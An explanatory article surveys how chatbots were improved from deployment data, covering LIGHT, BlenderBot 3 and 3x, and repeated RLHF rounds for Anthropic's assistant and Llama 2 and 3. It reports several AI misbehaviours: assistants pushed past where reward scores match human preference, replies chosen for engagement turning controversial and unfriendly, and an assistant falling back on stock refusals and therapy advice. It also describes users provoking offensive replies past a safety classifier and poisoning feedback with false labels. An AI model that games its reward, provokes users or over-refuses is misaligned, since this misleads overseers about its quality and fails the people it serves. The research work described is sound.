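Shuster and colleagues wanted users who talked because they enjoyed it. They used LIGHT, a text-based fantasy world from *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019). Crowd workers had described hundreds of locations and characters for it and written conversations between the characters. About 111,000 messages from these conversations served as the starting data.

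The team released a game on Facebook Messenger and advertised it to people interested in role-playing. The game gave each player a character, such as a mountain lion on a cliff, and paired the player with a chatbot in another role. Each wrote six messages. An automated "dungeon master" awarded stars according to how highly a model ranked the player's message among alternatives, and the stars counted towards a public leaderboard. After the conversation, the player could start another or leave.

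The software turned each conversation into training examples in which the target was always a line by the human and the chatbots' lines appeared only as context. Unlike the self-feeding chatbot, this system did not check whether the player was satisfied. Shuster and colleagues assumed that an engaged player would write a good reply even to a bad message.

They also tried removing conversations with low star totals, which made the model slightly worse. Accuracy fell from 87.06% to 86.69% when they removed the lowest-scoring 4%, which were mostly unfinished, and to 85.38% with a stricter cut-off. High-scoring conversations were more useful than the same number of low-scoring ones, but the low-scoring ones still helped.

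Like the first chatbot, the deployed models could only choose from existing messages, so the team could check every message for offensive language beforehand.

### The return per example

The paper describes three rounds, but the model in the first round was trained only on crowdsourced data, before anyone had played the game, so the results cover two retrainings. The figures are Hits@1/20 scores.

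| Test | Crowdsourced data only | + 50,982 game examples | + 180,010 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game conversations | 81.61 | 84.60 | 87.63 |
| Crowdsourced conversations | 87.12 | 87.65 | 87.72 |
| Crowdsourced, in new locations | 82.43 | 82.70 | 83.48 |

On the game conversations, the model gained 2.99 points from the first retraining and 3.03 from the second. The second retraining used three and a half times as many new examples, so the gain per new example was less than a third as large.

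| Points gained per 10,000 new examples | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Game conversations | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Crowdsourced conversations | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Crowdsourced, in new locations | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The gain per example fell by about 70% on the game test and almost to zero on the main crowdsourced test, where 180,010 examples added only 0.07 points. On the test in new locations, it fell only slightly. The second gain on that test was larger than the first, but both were below one point.

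The team also trained a version of BlenderBot that writes its own replies, but did not release it to players. The team measured this model's perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the real human reply. On game conversations, perplexity fell from 13.42 to 12.31 and then to 11.79. The second drop was about half the size of the first, despite much more new data.

Shuster and colleagues wrote that the improvements "have not saturated" and that more learning from players would improve the model further. Accuracy was still rising when they stopped, so their claim is compatible with diminishing returns. But if the number of examples needed for another three points grew by the same factor again, the next gain would take about 640,000 new lines. Each player had contributed about 17.5 lines on average, so the game would need about 36,000 more players. These figures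 are only a rough guide, because two retrainings are too few to establish a trend.

The way the team built the game test makes the second gain harder to interpret. All the test conversations came from the same period of play as the 180,010 examples used in the second retraining, so those examples may have helped more on this test than they would have on conversations with a later chatbot. The team also kept only complete conversations with at least nine stars. A similar kind of model had awarded the stars, so the test probably contains replies that are easy for such models to rank.

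Game players and crowd workers wrote differently, which helps explain why the gains did not carry over well to the older test. The word "stab" was 8.5 times as common in the game as in the crowdsourced conversations, "smiles" was 12.9 times as common, and "ur" was 93 times as common. Players wrote less about peasants and harvests. Game data is therefore good for training a model to talk with more game players, which was the purpose, but the gains are weak evidence of better conversation in general.

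### Cheaper data

Players were unpaid, so the reported cost of the data was the cost of the advertisements, about a fifth of the crowdsourcing price per message. According to the published version of the paper, *Dialogue in the Wild* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021), this figure compares all 462,000 game messages with the same number of crowdsourced ones. Half of the game messages came from chatbots and were not used as training targets. Counting only human messages, the price would be closer to two-fifths, still a large saving. These figures exclude the work of building and running the game.

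Game data also trained a more accurate model than the same amount of crowdsourced data, with 83.59% accuracy on held-out game conversations compared with 80.63%. Given this and the lower price of game data, the team estimated that reaching 80.63% cost more than eight times as much with crowdsourced data. An equal mixture of the two did best, at 87.2%.

The factor of eight applies only to game conversations. A model trained on human lines from the game, apparently without the crowdsourced data, scored 82.32% on held-out crowdsourced conversations. The model trained on crowdsourced data scored 87.12% on a separate test of the same kind, so the cheaper game data was probably worse for crowdsourced conversations.

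Shuster and colleagues also expected the price to fall over time, because better chatbots would keep players in the game for longer. Their own figures suggest that this effect is small. After each conversation, the software recorded whether the player started another, and the share who did is the continue rate. If it stays the same after every conversation, the average number of conversations per player is

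1 / (1 − continue rate).

At a rate of 72%, this is 3.57 conversations per player. The 1.3-point improvement that the team measured after the first retraining raises it to 3.75. Each player therefore supplies about 5% more data, which does little to offset a need for three and a half times as many examples.

### What kept people playing

The team also used the continue rate to measure what players thought of the models. The software picked a chatbot at random for each conversation, so the team could compare several versions during the same period. The table shows the average effect of each change.

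| Change | Effect on the continue rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Adding the first 50,982 game examples | +1.3 ± 0.7 |
| Training the model not to repeat earlier messages | +2.6 ± 1.3 |
| Favouring specific replies over generic ones | +2.5 ± 1.1 |
| Using a model with 622 million parameters instead of 90 million | −3.2 ± 0.7 |

The new data raised the continue rate, but if the margins are standard errors, the increase is less than two standard errors from zero. Two adjustments to how the model trained and chose its replies each had about twice the effect. Giving players three ways to continue instead of one also had about twice the effect, raising the rate by 3.3 points with the same model. An increase over the life of such a product could therefore come largely from changes to its design, which is why random assignment matters. The paper gives no continue rate for the models trained on all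 the game data, so it is unclear whether the second retraining affected how often players continued.

The larger model's poor result was unexpected because it made fewer mistakes. To explain the result, the team had crowd workers hold about 90 conversations with each model and mark the faults in its messages.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Wrong character or location | 9.1% | 5.3% |
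| Off-topic messages | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Repetitive or boring messages | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Overall rating | 3.67 | 3.69 |

The larger model was more accurate but duller, and its messages were two words shorter on average. The paid workers rated the two models almost the same overall, but unpaid players stopped talking to the larger one more often. Paid workers will sit through a boring conversation, so a test that relies on them, like the one used for the self-feeding chatbot, could easily miss this problem.

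Keeping people talking is not always a good goal, though. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used conversations from a later public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to train models that predict how a user will respond. For each message, the chatbot wrote 20 possible replies and sent the one these models scored highest. When the score was the chance that the user would reply, 24.5% of the chatbot's messages were controversial, up from 17.0%, and 12.5% were unfriendly, up from 9.0%, and human judges did not prefer these replies. Choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words cut controversial messages to 8.5%, and judges preferred the replies chosen this way.

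LIGHT used the continue rate to compare models, not to train them, so the metric was less likely to produce models that provoked players. But a team that repeatedly released whichever model had the highest continue rate could end up selecting for that behaviour.

### Human lines and the chatbot's own lines

Both teams tried training on the chatbot's messages, and it made their models much worse. These messages made up half of the total, so using them would double the data without collecting more conversations. Shuster and colleagues trained one model on the human lines from the game and another on the chatbots' lines.

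| Training targets | Accuracy on game conversations | Accuracy on crowdsourced conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human lines | 86.05% | 82.32% |
| Chatbots' lines | 73.96% | 77.56% |

The test is to identify which reply a person wrote, so it favours the model trained on human-written lines. But the chatbots were also supposed to reach a human standard.

For the model that writes its own replies, labelling the data removed most of the harm from the chatbots' lines. The team marked each training line as human or machine, trained the model on both kinds, and asked for human-style replies during testing. Perplexity on game conversations was 12.10, compared with 12.05 for training on human lines alone and 15.15 for chatbots' lines alone. The chatbots' lines still brought no benefit on this test.

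A more obvious solution is to keep only the chatbot's good messages. In the experiment by Hancock and colleagues, a chatbot with 20,000 starting examples scored 30.3%. Adding 33,000 of its own messages lowered the score to 19.3%, and adding only those from conversations with high estimated satisfaction still lowered it to 22.7%. The team then trained a classifier on more than 34,000 ratings to pick out excellent messages. Even when it had to find only a tenth of the excellent messages, at least 30% of its choices were wrong. Good replies look like any other normal conversation, so they are harder to pick out than complaints, which tend to resemble one another.

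*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) cites a long record of success in training models on their own output, as well as cases of collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) examines how outside checking can make such data useful. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* gives an example in which live users described abstract shapes for a model to select. The user's next message usually made it clear whether the selection was right, and messages that the model interpreted as approval were seldom complaints. The best version trained on its own approved selections and a small set of human games. Its success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. When the team retested the original model at the end for comparison, it succeeded 33% of the time.

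## BlenderBot 3: learning from a public release

Meta launched BlenderBot 3 on August 5, 2022, as a public chatbot that would improve through conversations with its users. Most players had behaved well in LIGHT, where they played a role, but people could talk about anything on the BlenderBot 3 website, and about a quarter of the conversations contained a good deal of abuse or provocation. The team therefore had to work out which users to learn from, as well as what to learn from them.

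### The release and its reception

The technical paper *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, internet access and a long-term memory. According to Meta AI's launch announcement, also cited as *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the model was about 58 times as large as BlenderBot 2. Meta published the smaller versions openly and offered researchers access to the largest on request.

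Only adults in the United States could use the website. They had to accept that the chatbot was for research and entertainment and could make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke such statements deliberately. A checkbox that stayed on screen let them keep a conversation out of the data that Meta planned to share.

Users could give each of the chatbot's messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could choose a reason, such as "off-topic", "nonsensical" or "rude", and explain the problem in their own words. If a separate safety classifier flagged a reply as unsafe, a stock message replaced it.

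Within days, users were posting offensive replies that had got past the classifier. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) describes screenshots from Jeff Horwitz, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter. In one, the chatbot wrote that Donald Trump was still president, and in another it described Jews as "overrepresented among America's super rich". Geo News (2022) quotes a reply to the BBC in which the chatbot wrote that Mark Zuckerberg's company "exploits people for money".

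Journalists compared the chatbot to Microsoft's Tay. But Silicon UK's *Meta Gathers AI Data As Chatbot Calls Zuckerberg ‘Creepy’* points out that BlenderBot 3 did not learn from users in real time. Early users could provoke it, but nothing they said could change the model until Meta retrained it.

Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the demo on August 8. By then it had collected 70,000 conversations, and users had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate. That figure is low partly because most users don't rate most messages. When paid workers later judged a sample of messages from the first three and a half months, they found 1.1% inappropriate, about ten times the share users had flagged.

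### Which kind of feedback helps most

Meta had already tested the approach with paid workers. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, asked 152 people what they would want from a chatbot with internet access. Their answers produced 1,108 tasks, such as finding child-friendly resorts in Nassau or choosing gravel for a driveway. Workers then attempted the tasks with several chatbots in over 14,000 conversations.

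The worker marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, the worker explained what was wrong and indicated whether the chatbot had searched for the wrong thing, overlooked a useful search result or written a poor answer for some other reason. The worker then supplied a better search query, the relevant passage or a better answer. The software used this correction in the next turn, so the conversation could make progress even with a weak chatbot.

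The team fine-tuned the models directly on the corrected answers and used corrected queries and passages to train the earlier steps. For written complaints, it used the self-feeding chatbot's method of training the models to predict the complaint as a separate task.

A thumbs-down doesn't include a better answer, so the team tried three ways of using the ratings:

- **Reranking:** a reward model trained on the ratings scores several possible replies, and the chatbot sends the best one.
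- **Reward-based learning:** the team fine-tunes the chatbot on the replies that the reward model scores highest.
- **Director:** the chatbot has a second output that estimates, for each possible next word, whether it belongs in a good reply. It combines this estimate with the usual probability of the word.

The table shows the percentage of replies that workers judged good. Both chatbots have about 3 billion parameters, but SeeKeR chooses information from its search results in a separate step before writing an answer.

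| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Ratings, with reranking | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Ratings, with reward-based learning | 36.4 | – |
| Ratings, with Director | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Written complaints | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Corrected answers | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrections to each step | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Corrections to each step and ratings, with Director | 47.0 | 59.1 |

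Every kind of feedback helped, and the most detailed kind helped most. Simple ratings with Director worked better than corrected answers for SeeKeR, but worse for BlenderBot 2. SeeKeR without any feedback beat BlenderBot 2 with all of the feedback, so the design of the chatbot mattered more than the feedback.

Corrections to a step mainly improved that step. In BlenderBot 2, the corrections cut the share of replies with a bad search query from 12.1% to 8.4%, but the share that used the search results badly rose from 18.6% to 20.8%. BlenderBot 2 has no separate step for choosing a passage, so the team could not train that skill directly.

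The feedback also seems to have helped a much larger model. BlenderBot 3, which trained on the corrections workers had given small chatbots, gave good replies 64.8% of the time. OPT-175B, the language model it was built from, did so 43.0% of the time when given a few worked examples. BlenderBot 3 also trained on other conversations, so the corrections account for only part of that difference.

#### A second round

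The team had workers talk to the retrained chatbots and again collected feedback. It then trained SeeKeR with Director on the larger collection, which had 9,817 training conversations, up from 5,592. The scores below are F1 against the workers' corrected answers.

| Test | No feedback | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 18.1 | 19.3 | 20.1 |
| Test on familiar tasks | 18.2 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
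| Test on new tasks | 20.8 | 20.9 | 21.5 |

The second round improved results less than the first on familiar tasks and more on new ones. Xu and colleagues call the second-round gains significant, but each is less than a point, and the score is imperfect because a good reply can share few words with the one a worker wrote. Workers did not judge the second-round version of SeeKeR, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed the improvement.

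The paid workers had to give feedback on every reply. The team warned that asking the public for so much detail might drive people away, and suggested that thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or ordinary written complaints would probably suit a public website better.

### Turning bad replies into good ones

Users of the public demo rated only about 5% to 6% of the chatbot's messages. They might complain in the conversation, but few would write a better answer. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) used such complaints to produce better answers automatically.

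To imitate a public release, they took the workers' conversations from the preparatory study and hid 80% of the ratings and corrections. They kept all the written complaints. Their method, called Juicer, has four steps:

1. Train one model to recognize bad replies and another to correct them, using the remaining 20% of the feedback.
2. Use the first model to label all the unrated replies as good or bad.
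3. For each bad reply, give the second model the conversation and the complaint. It writes 60 possible corrections, and the first model picks the best.
4. Retrain the chatbot on the good replies and the corrections.

A complaint is more useful if it hints at a better reply. A request to go back to talking about fruit does this, while "You are talking nonsense!" only identifies a bad reply. The team roughly tested whether a complaint was useful by checking how closely the chatbot's next message resembled the complaint. About 62% of cases passed, and only these went into the training data.

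| BlenderBot 2 trained on | Good replies | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| The remaining corrected answers | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| Juicer's data | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| Juicer's data, with Director | 45.5% | 3.34 |
| All the original feedback, with Director | 47.0% | 3.38 |

With a fifth of the ratings and corrections, the best version came within 1.5 points of the version that had all of them. The automatic corrections accounted for less than half of the improvement. The few human corrections alone added 6.2 points, and Juicer without Director added another 2.5 but left the average rating about where it started.

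The method also relies on users complaining whenever a reply is bad. In the workers' conversations, seeing the next human message raised the first model's accuracy at recognizing bad replies from about 75% to 96%. On messages from the public demo, its accuracy was 56.6% without the next message and 59.7% with it, where guessing would get 50%. The result was poor partly because the team had not trained the model on the demo's conversations, but real users also had no obligation to explain what was wrong. With public data, the same method would therefore probably have achieved less than the 45.5%.

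### Users who give false feedback

A public chatbot also attracts people who praise its bad replies for fun. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to filter out such feedback. They trained a classifier to separate safe messages from offensive ones, using sets of 200 messages from simulated users who contributed about ten each. The messages came from the offensive-language project by Dinan and colleagues, so the team knew the correct labels and could add false ones.

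The first filter scores each message separately. It divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to check the labels in the remaining part. If the model's prediction differs from the user's label, the filter removes the message.

A second filter counts these disagreements for each user and removes everything from users with too many. A combined filter removes the worst users completely, then removes suspicious messages from everyone else. The softest filter gives each message the score

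α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other messages

and removes messages with low scores. Trust in a message is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, and α sets how much the message itself counts. If a label has a trust of 0.6 but the user's other labels average 0.2, then with α at 0.5 the score is 0.4. The same label from a user whose others average 0.9 would score 0.75.

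The table gives the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled test messages. In every column except the first, half the users act in bad faith.

| Filter | All users honest | Reverse most labels | Label everything safe | Label at random | Write subtle abuse and label it safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 16% | 21% |
| By message | 5% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 20% | 13% | 38% |
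| By user, then by message | 5% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 5% |

The combined filter worked best overall. Removing whole users was often too harsh, because even the users who reversed labels got a fifth of them right. Filtering only single messages made no use of the fact that people who give false feedback usually do it repeatedly.

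None of the filters helped against users who wrote subtle abuse and labelled it safe, and those in the table increased the error rate. Nobody in this test had labelled similar messages correctly, so the model had no correct labels to compare with the false ones. Ju and colleagues consider this a realistic attack.

They compared the filters only with no bad-faith users and with half the users acting in bad faith. When everyone is honest, most filters do slight harm because they remove some good data. A real chatbot's share of bad-faith users may well be between none and half, where the filters' benefits are unknown. The researchers also varied the share of reversed labels without using a filter. The error rate rose steadily from 4% with none reversed to about 50%, no better than guessing, with half reversed.

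The team also checked 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. It identified poor-quality messages more accurately when it considered a user's other messages than when it scored each message alone. But the team did not retrain a chatbot in this test, and it left open whether errors would build up over repeated rounds or correct themselves.

### What the public conversations contained

Meta released the public data in 2023, along with a retrained model called BlenderBot 3x. The release has more than 353,000 conversations, with about 6.2 million messages and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* on the 227,637 conversations collected up to November 17, 2022.

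The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Paid workers then judged a sample of messages from both sides.

| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Good messages from people | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Good messages from the chatbot | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Inappropriate messages from people | 4.8% | 23.0% |
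| Inappropriate messages from the chatbot | 0.6% | 2.4% |

Users' hostility depended partly on publicity. In a small trial that Meta had advertised before the launch, people were much less hostile than after it and talked far less about divisive politics or Meta itself. The news coverage therefore probably changed the data as well as the chatbot's reputation.

A thumbs-up carried little information. Workers judged that 89.7% of the messages users had liked were good, but they judged the same of 82.5% of the messages nobody had rated. Dislikes were more informative, although workers still judged that 45.8% of the messages users had marked inappropriate were good.

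The team trained reward models on these judgments. A model based on 94,428 public reactions, some of which were set aside for testing, agreed with the paid workers 80.7% of the time. Filtering out unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. A model based on only 22,928 judgments from paid workers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered public reactions raised that to 89.2%. The test consisted of workers' judgments, which favours the model trained on them, but paid labels were clearly still needed even with free public feedback.

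### From BlenderBot 3 to BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues first used a version with 3 billion parameters to compare ways of using the data. The table shows the reward model's ratings of the replies.

| Data added from the public demo | Replies judged good |
|---|---|
| None | 82.9% |
| People's messages | 79.0% |
| All of the chatbot's messages | 84.2% |
| The chatbot's messages that users had rated | 85.1% |
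| The chatbot's messages, labelled by a reward model trained only on public reactions | 89.5% |
| The chatbot's messages, labelled by the full reward model | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second iteration | 94.5% |

Training the chatbot to imitate people's messages had worked well in LIGHT, but it made BlenderBot 3 worse. Many users of the public demo wrote poor or abusive messages, and people and chatbots had different roles in the conversation, unlike in LIGHT. Training on the chatbot's own messages had done harm in LIGHT, but it helped here once the reward model had separated the good messages from the bad.

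Separating good replies from bad ones mattered because the team trained the chatbot on both. It trained the chatbot to imitate the good replies in the usual way, and applied a method called the Cringe loss to the bad ones. For each word in a bad reply, this method picks another word that the chatbot rates as likely and trains the chatbot to rate it above the original. The chatbot then generates new replies, the reward model labels them, and training continues with these added. Each iteration uses the same stored conversations, so it is not a new round of interaction with people.

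The team ran three iterations on the full model. Paid workers judged its replies in 213 public conversations that had not been used to train the reward model.

| | BlenderBot 3 | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 (BlenderBot 3x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 85.3% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Off-topic | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

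The share of bad replies fell from 14.7% to 5.6%, a much larger improvement than the automatic scores had shown for the second round of the preparatory study. The three iterations cut the share by 3.4, 2.2 and 3.5 points, so the gains did not steadily shrink. But before the second iteration, the team noticed that the reward model was missing some bad replies. They added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and kept only labels with a model confidence above 80%. Some of the later improvement probably came from these changes, so the three results are weak evidence that simply repeating the process would keep helping.

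A newer base model did not produce the same gain. The team fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama on BlenderBot 3's original tasks, without the public data, and workers judged 75.8% of its replies to be good. Llama was smaller and its initial training had focused less on conversation, but the result is still an exception to the pattern that a better base model helps as much as more feedback.

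The test conversations were all safe, so the 94.4% does not cover hostile users. Xu and colleagues also put BlenderBot 3x on the public website and compared it with BlenderBot 3 over 957 conversations. Users liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages and 2.12% of the older model's. They disliked 1.40% and 1.63% respectively, a difference small enough to be chance. Users marked fewer of BlenderBot 3x's messages as off-topic but slightly more as nonsensical or repetitive, whereas the paid workers had found improvements in all three.

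#### Learning when to change the subject

Training for better replies did not by itself make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the 3-billion-parameter version gave safe replies 64.2% of the time before this training and 59.8% after it. The team then trained it to answer unsafe messages with a stock sentence suggesting another topic. This raised the figure to 99.4%, but the chatbot used the sentence far too often, and the share of its replies that the reward model classified as good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%.

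Varying the stock reply to mention the topic helped. Applying the Cringe loss to stock replies in harmless conversations also helped, because it taught the chatbot when not to use them. With both changes, the chatbot gave safe replies 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations, and the share of good replies returned to 90.4%. The same safety classifier selected the unsafe training examples and graded the results, so the real failure rate was probably higher.

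The team also retrained that classifier on the public data. Its F1 for detecting unsafe messages rose from 51.4 to 98.4 on the demo's conversations, but the first figure is artificially low because the old classifier had been filtering the demo and the data included its failures. Retraining lowered its F1 from 86.2 to 78.7 on the attacks that Dinan and colleagues had collected from paid workers.

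### The published record

When Meta AI launched BlenderBot 3, it planned to keep improving the model with users' feedback and to release updated versions. The project page by Xu and colleagues presents BlenderBot 3x and the public data, and lists no later version. The results published in 2023 cover one large public collection, a retrained model and a short public test of that model. They do not include a model trained on conversations with BlenderBot 3x, so they do not show whether a second public round would have brought as much improvement as the first.

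## Repeated rounds of human comparisons for large language models

Meta's later assistants went through many rounds of training with paid workers instead of the public, as did an early assistant from Anthropic, the company that now makes Claude. Because these models write free text, the workers mostly chose the better of two answers rather than supplying a correct one.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its assistant, gives a practical reason for using human comparisons. After paying for 27,540 handwritten examples, the team found that the model's own answers were often as good as those people had written, but people can still judge which of two answers is better when they couldn't have written either.

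### From comparisons to a new assistant

A round now has four steps:

1. Workers chat with the current assistant, which offers two answers at each turn, and pick one.
2. The developers train a reward model to give the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one.
3. They train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.
4. Workers chat with the new assistant and compare its answers.

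The scores have a definite meaning. The reward model estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%.

Two methods are common for the third step. Rejection sampling, which Meta tried on BlenderBot 2 as "reward-based learning", trains the assistant on its own highest-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant gradually to raise its average score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

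### Why old comparisons lose value

The first reward model learns from human comparisons of the first assistant's answers. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers that score higher than almost anything in those comparisons, where the reward model has the least data. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the reward model's high scores then no longer match human preferences. Collecting new comparisons of the new assistant's answers helps, but the survey calls this expensive and slow.

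Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the problem at Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained an assistant against only one of them. The two models' scores for the assistant agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, so some of the apparent improvement showed up only in its scores. Both models had learned from the same kind of old answers and may share some mistakes, so the scores could overstate the improvement by more than the difference between them.

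Old comparisons are also too easy. Knowing which of two mediocre answers is better is little help in choosing between two good ones. The judges may change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses public votes on models that stayed the same for months to argue that people's standards have risen.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Bai and colleagues hired crowd workers to ask a 52-billion-parameter assistant for help with any task they could put in writing. In other conversations, the workers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the worse of two replies. In the last phase, which lasted about five weeks, the team retrained the reward model and the assistant roughly once a week, each time from scratch on the old and new comparisons together.

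Reinforcement learning tends to make an assistant's answers less varied, which would make the next comparisons less varied too. The team therefore gave the workers several versions of the assistant at once.

| Assistant that wrote the answers | Comparisons for helpfulness | Comparisons from attacks | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Original with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
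| Weekly retrained assistants | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The last column shows how often the final reward model predicted the workers' choices on new examples of each kind, where guessing would get 50%. It did worst on the newest answers, even though it had trained on some of them, because two good answers are harder to tell apart. The workers' choices were also noisy, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

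Accuracy improved more slowly as the data grew. For the helpfulness comparisons collected before the weekly phase, a formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their results implies that each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point of accuracy.

#### Repeated against one-off collection

Workers clearly preferred the assistant from the weekly phase to one trained only on the earlier data. But the weekly-phase assistant had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a fairer test. They trained one assistant on the 44,000 comparisons from the original assistant, and another on the same total number, with about 15,000 from each row of the table. Both used the same settings and were trained only for helpfulness. Workers again clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

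This is good evidence that comparisons of responses from improved assistants are more useful than the same number from the original. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, and it doesn't show whether the fifth week added as much as the first. Bai and colleagues also warn that their workforce changed and probably improved during the project, which would make later comparisons better regardless of the weekly updates.

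The workers' preferences were also the measure that the loop was trying to improve. During the weekly phase, the reward model, which estimated those preferences automatically, predicted a much larger gain than the workers' choices showed. This was partly because it had scored single replies to stored conversations, while the workers held whole conversations with the assistant.

Even the workers' judgments are an imperfect guide to quality. Workers preferred the final assistant's answers to professional writers' answers about 57% of the time, but they also often preferred answers with broken web links.

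The independent tests measured the effect of RLHF in general rather than repeated data collection. RLHF improved larger models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, except trivia questions, but lowered small models' scores. Large models also improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but those models had not been trained on any of the weekly data. The fair test of repeated collection relied only on workers' preferences.

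As a side effect of the loop, some earlier assistants also recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the attack conversations, in which workers always chose the more harmful answer. These conversations gave the assistant examples of what to avoid but few good ways to handle a difficult request, and it could score highly with a stock refusal.

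### Llama 2: 14 batches and five versions

Meta collected comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches, the first with 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth with 249,356. The total was about 1.4 million, more than eight times Anthropic's. Workers wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model and recorded how much better their choice was. The team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and produced five successive RLHF versions of the assistant.

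The strength of a worker's preference made a large difference to how well the helpfulness reward model could predict it.

| The worker's verdict on the chosen answer | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% |

As the assistant improved, near-ties made up a rapidly growing share of each batch, so more and more of the money went on comparisons like the one in the fourth row. Each comparison also took longer to read, because the average example nearly doubled in length between the first batch and the last. Even so, the reward models' accuracy kept rising as the batches accumulated and had not levelled off when collection ended. The batches also became far larger, so each additional comparison may still have improved accuracy less than earlier ones did.

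#### What the third version forgot

Although old comparisons may lose value, discarding old training answers can make a model worse at some tasks. The first three versions improved overall, but the third was worse than the first two at writing poems that rhyme. The team had trained it only on the best answers from the second. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier ones, which they say fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, though they give no figures.

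The team could check for such losses using data that Meta was already paying for, because in the next batch workers compared answers from the new version with answers from the previous one.

#### Three judges

Meta used its newest reward models to choose among candidate models in each round, and used human evaluation only for major versions. To track progress, it compared the assistant with the March 2023 version of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

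| Judge | Llama 2 against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Meta's own reward models | Ahead on both helpfulness and safety after version 3 |
| GPT-4 | Smaller lead, but over 60% wins for the final version |
| Human raters | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |

Llama 2's lead shrank as the judge became more independent of the training. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the human raters saw a different and larger set of prompts. The raters also agreed with each other least when two models were close. Still, judging by the reward models alone, Llama 2 would have seemed well ahead of a model that people rated about equal to it. The human test was not fully independent either, since Meta chose the prompts and left out coding and reasoning.

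A more direct measure of safety is the number of prompts that draw a harmful answer per attacker per hour. Over several rounds of attacks on the smallest model, it fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On average, each new version resisted 90% of the attacks that had worked on the previous one. These figures come from Meta's own attackers, whose growing skill may hide some of the improvement.

The independent tests in the report compare the models only before and after all the fine-tuning, so they don't separate the effect of the handwritten examples from that of each RLHF version. The largest model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 50.2% to 64.1%, and its toxic answers on another test fell from 24.6% to almost zero. Outsiders can't easily measure these effects separately, because, as *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out, neither Anthropic nor Meta made its data, models and training details fully available.

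### Llama 3's six rounds and newer recipes

Meta ran six rounds of human comparisons for Llama 3 in 2024. In each round, it collected new comparisons and new training answers, many of them written by the latest models. Workers could also improve the answer they had chosen, which gave the reward model a ranking of three answers instead of two.

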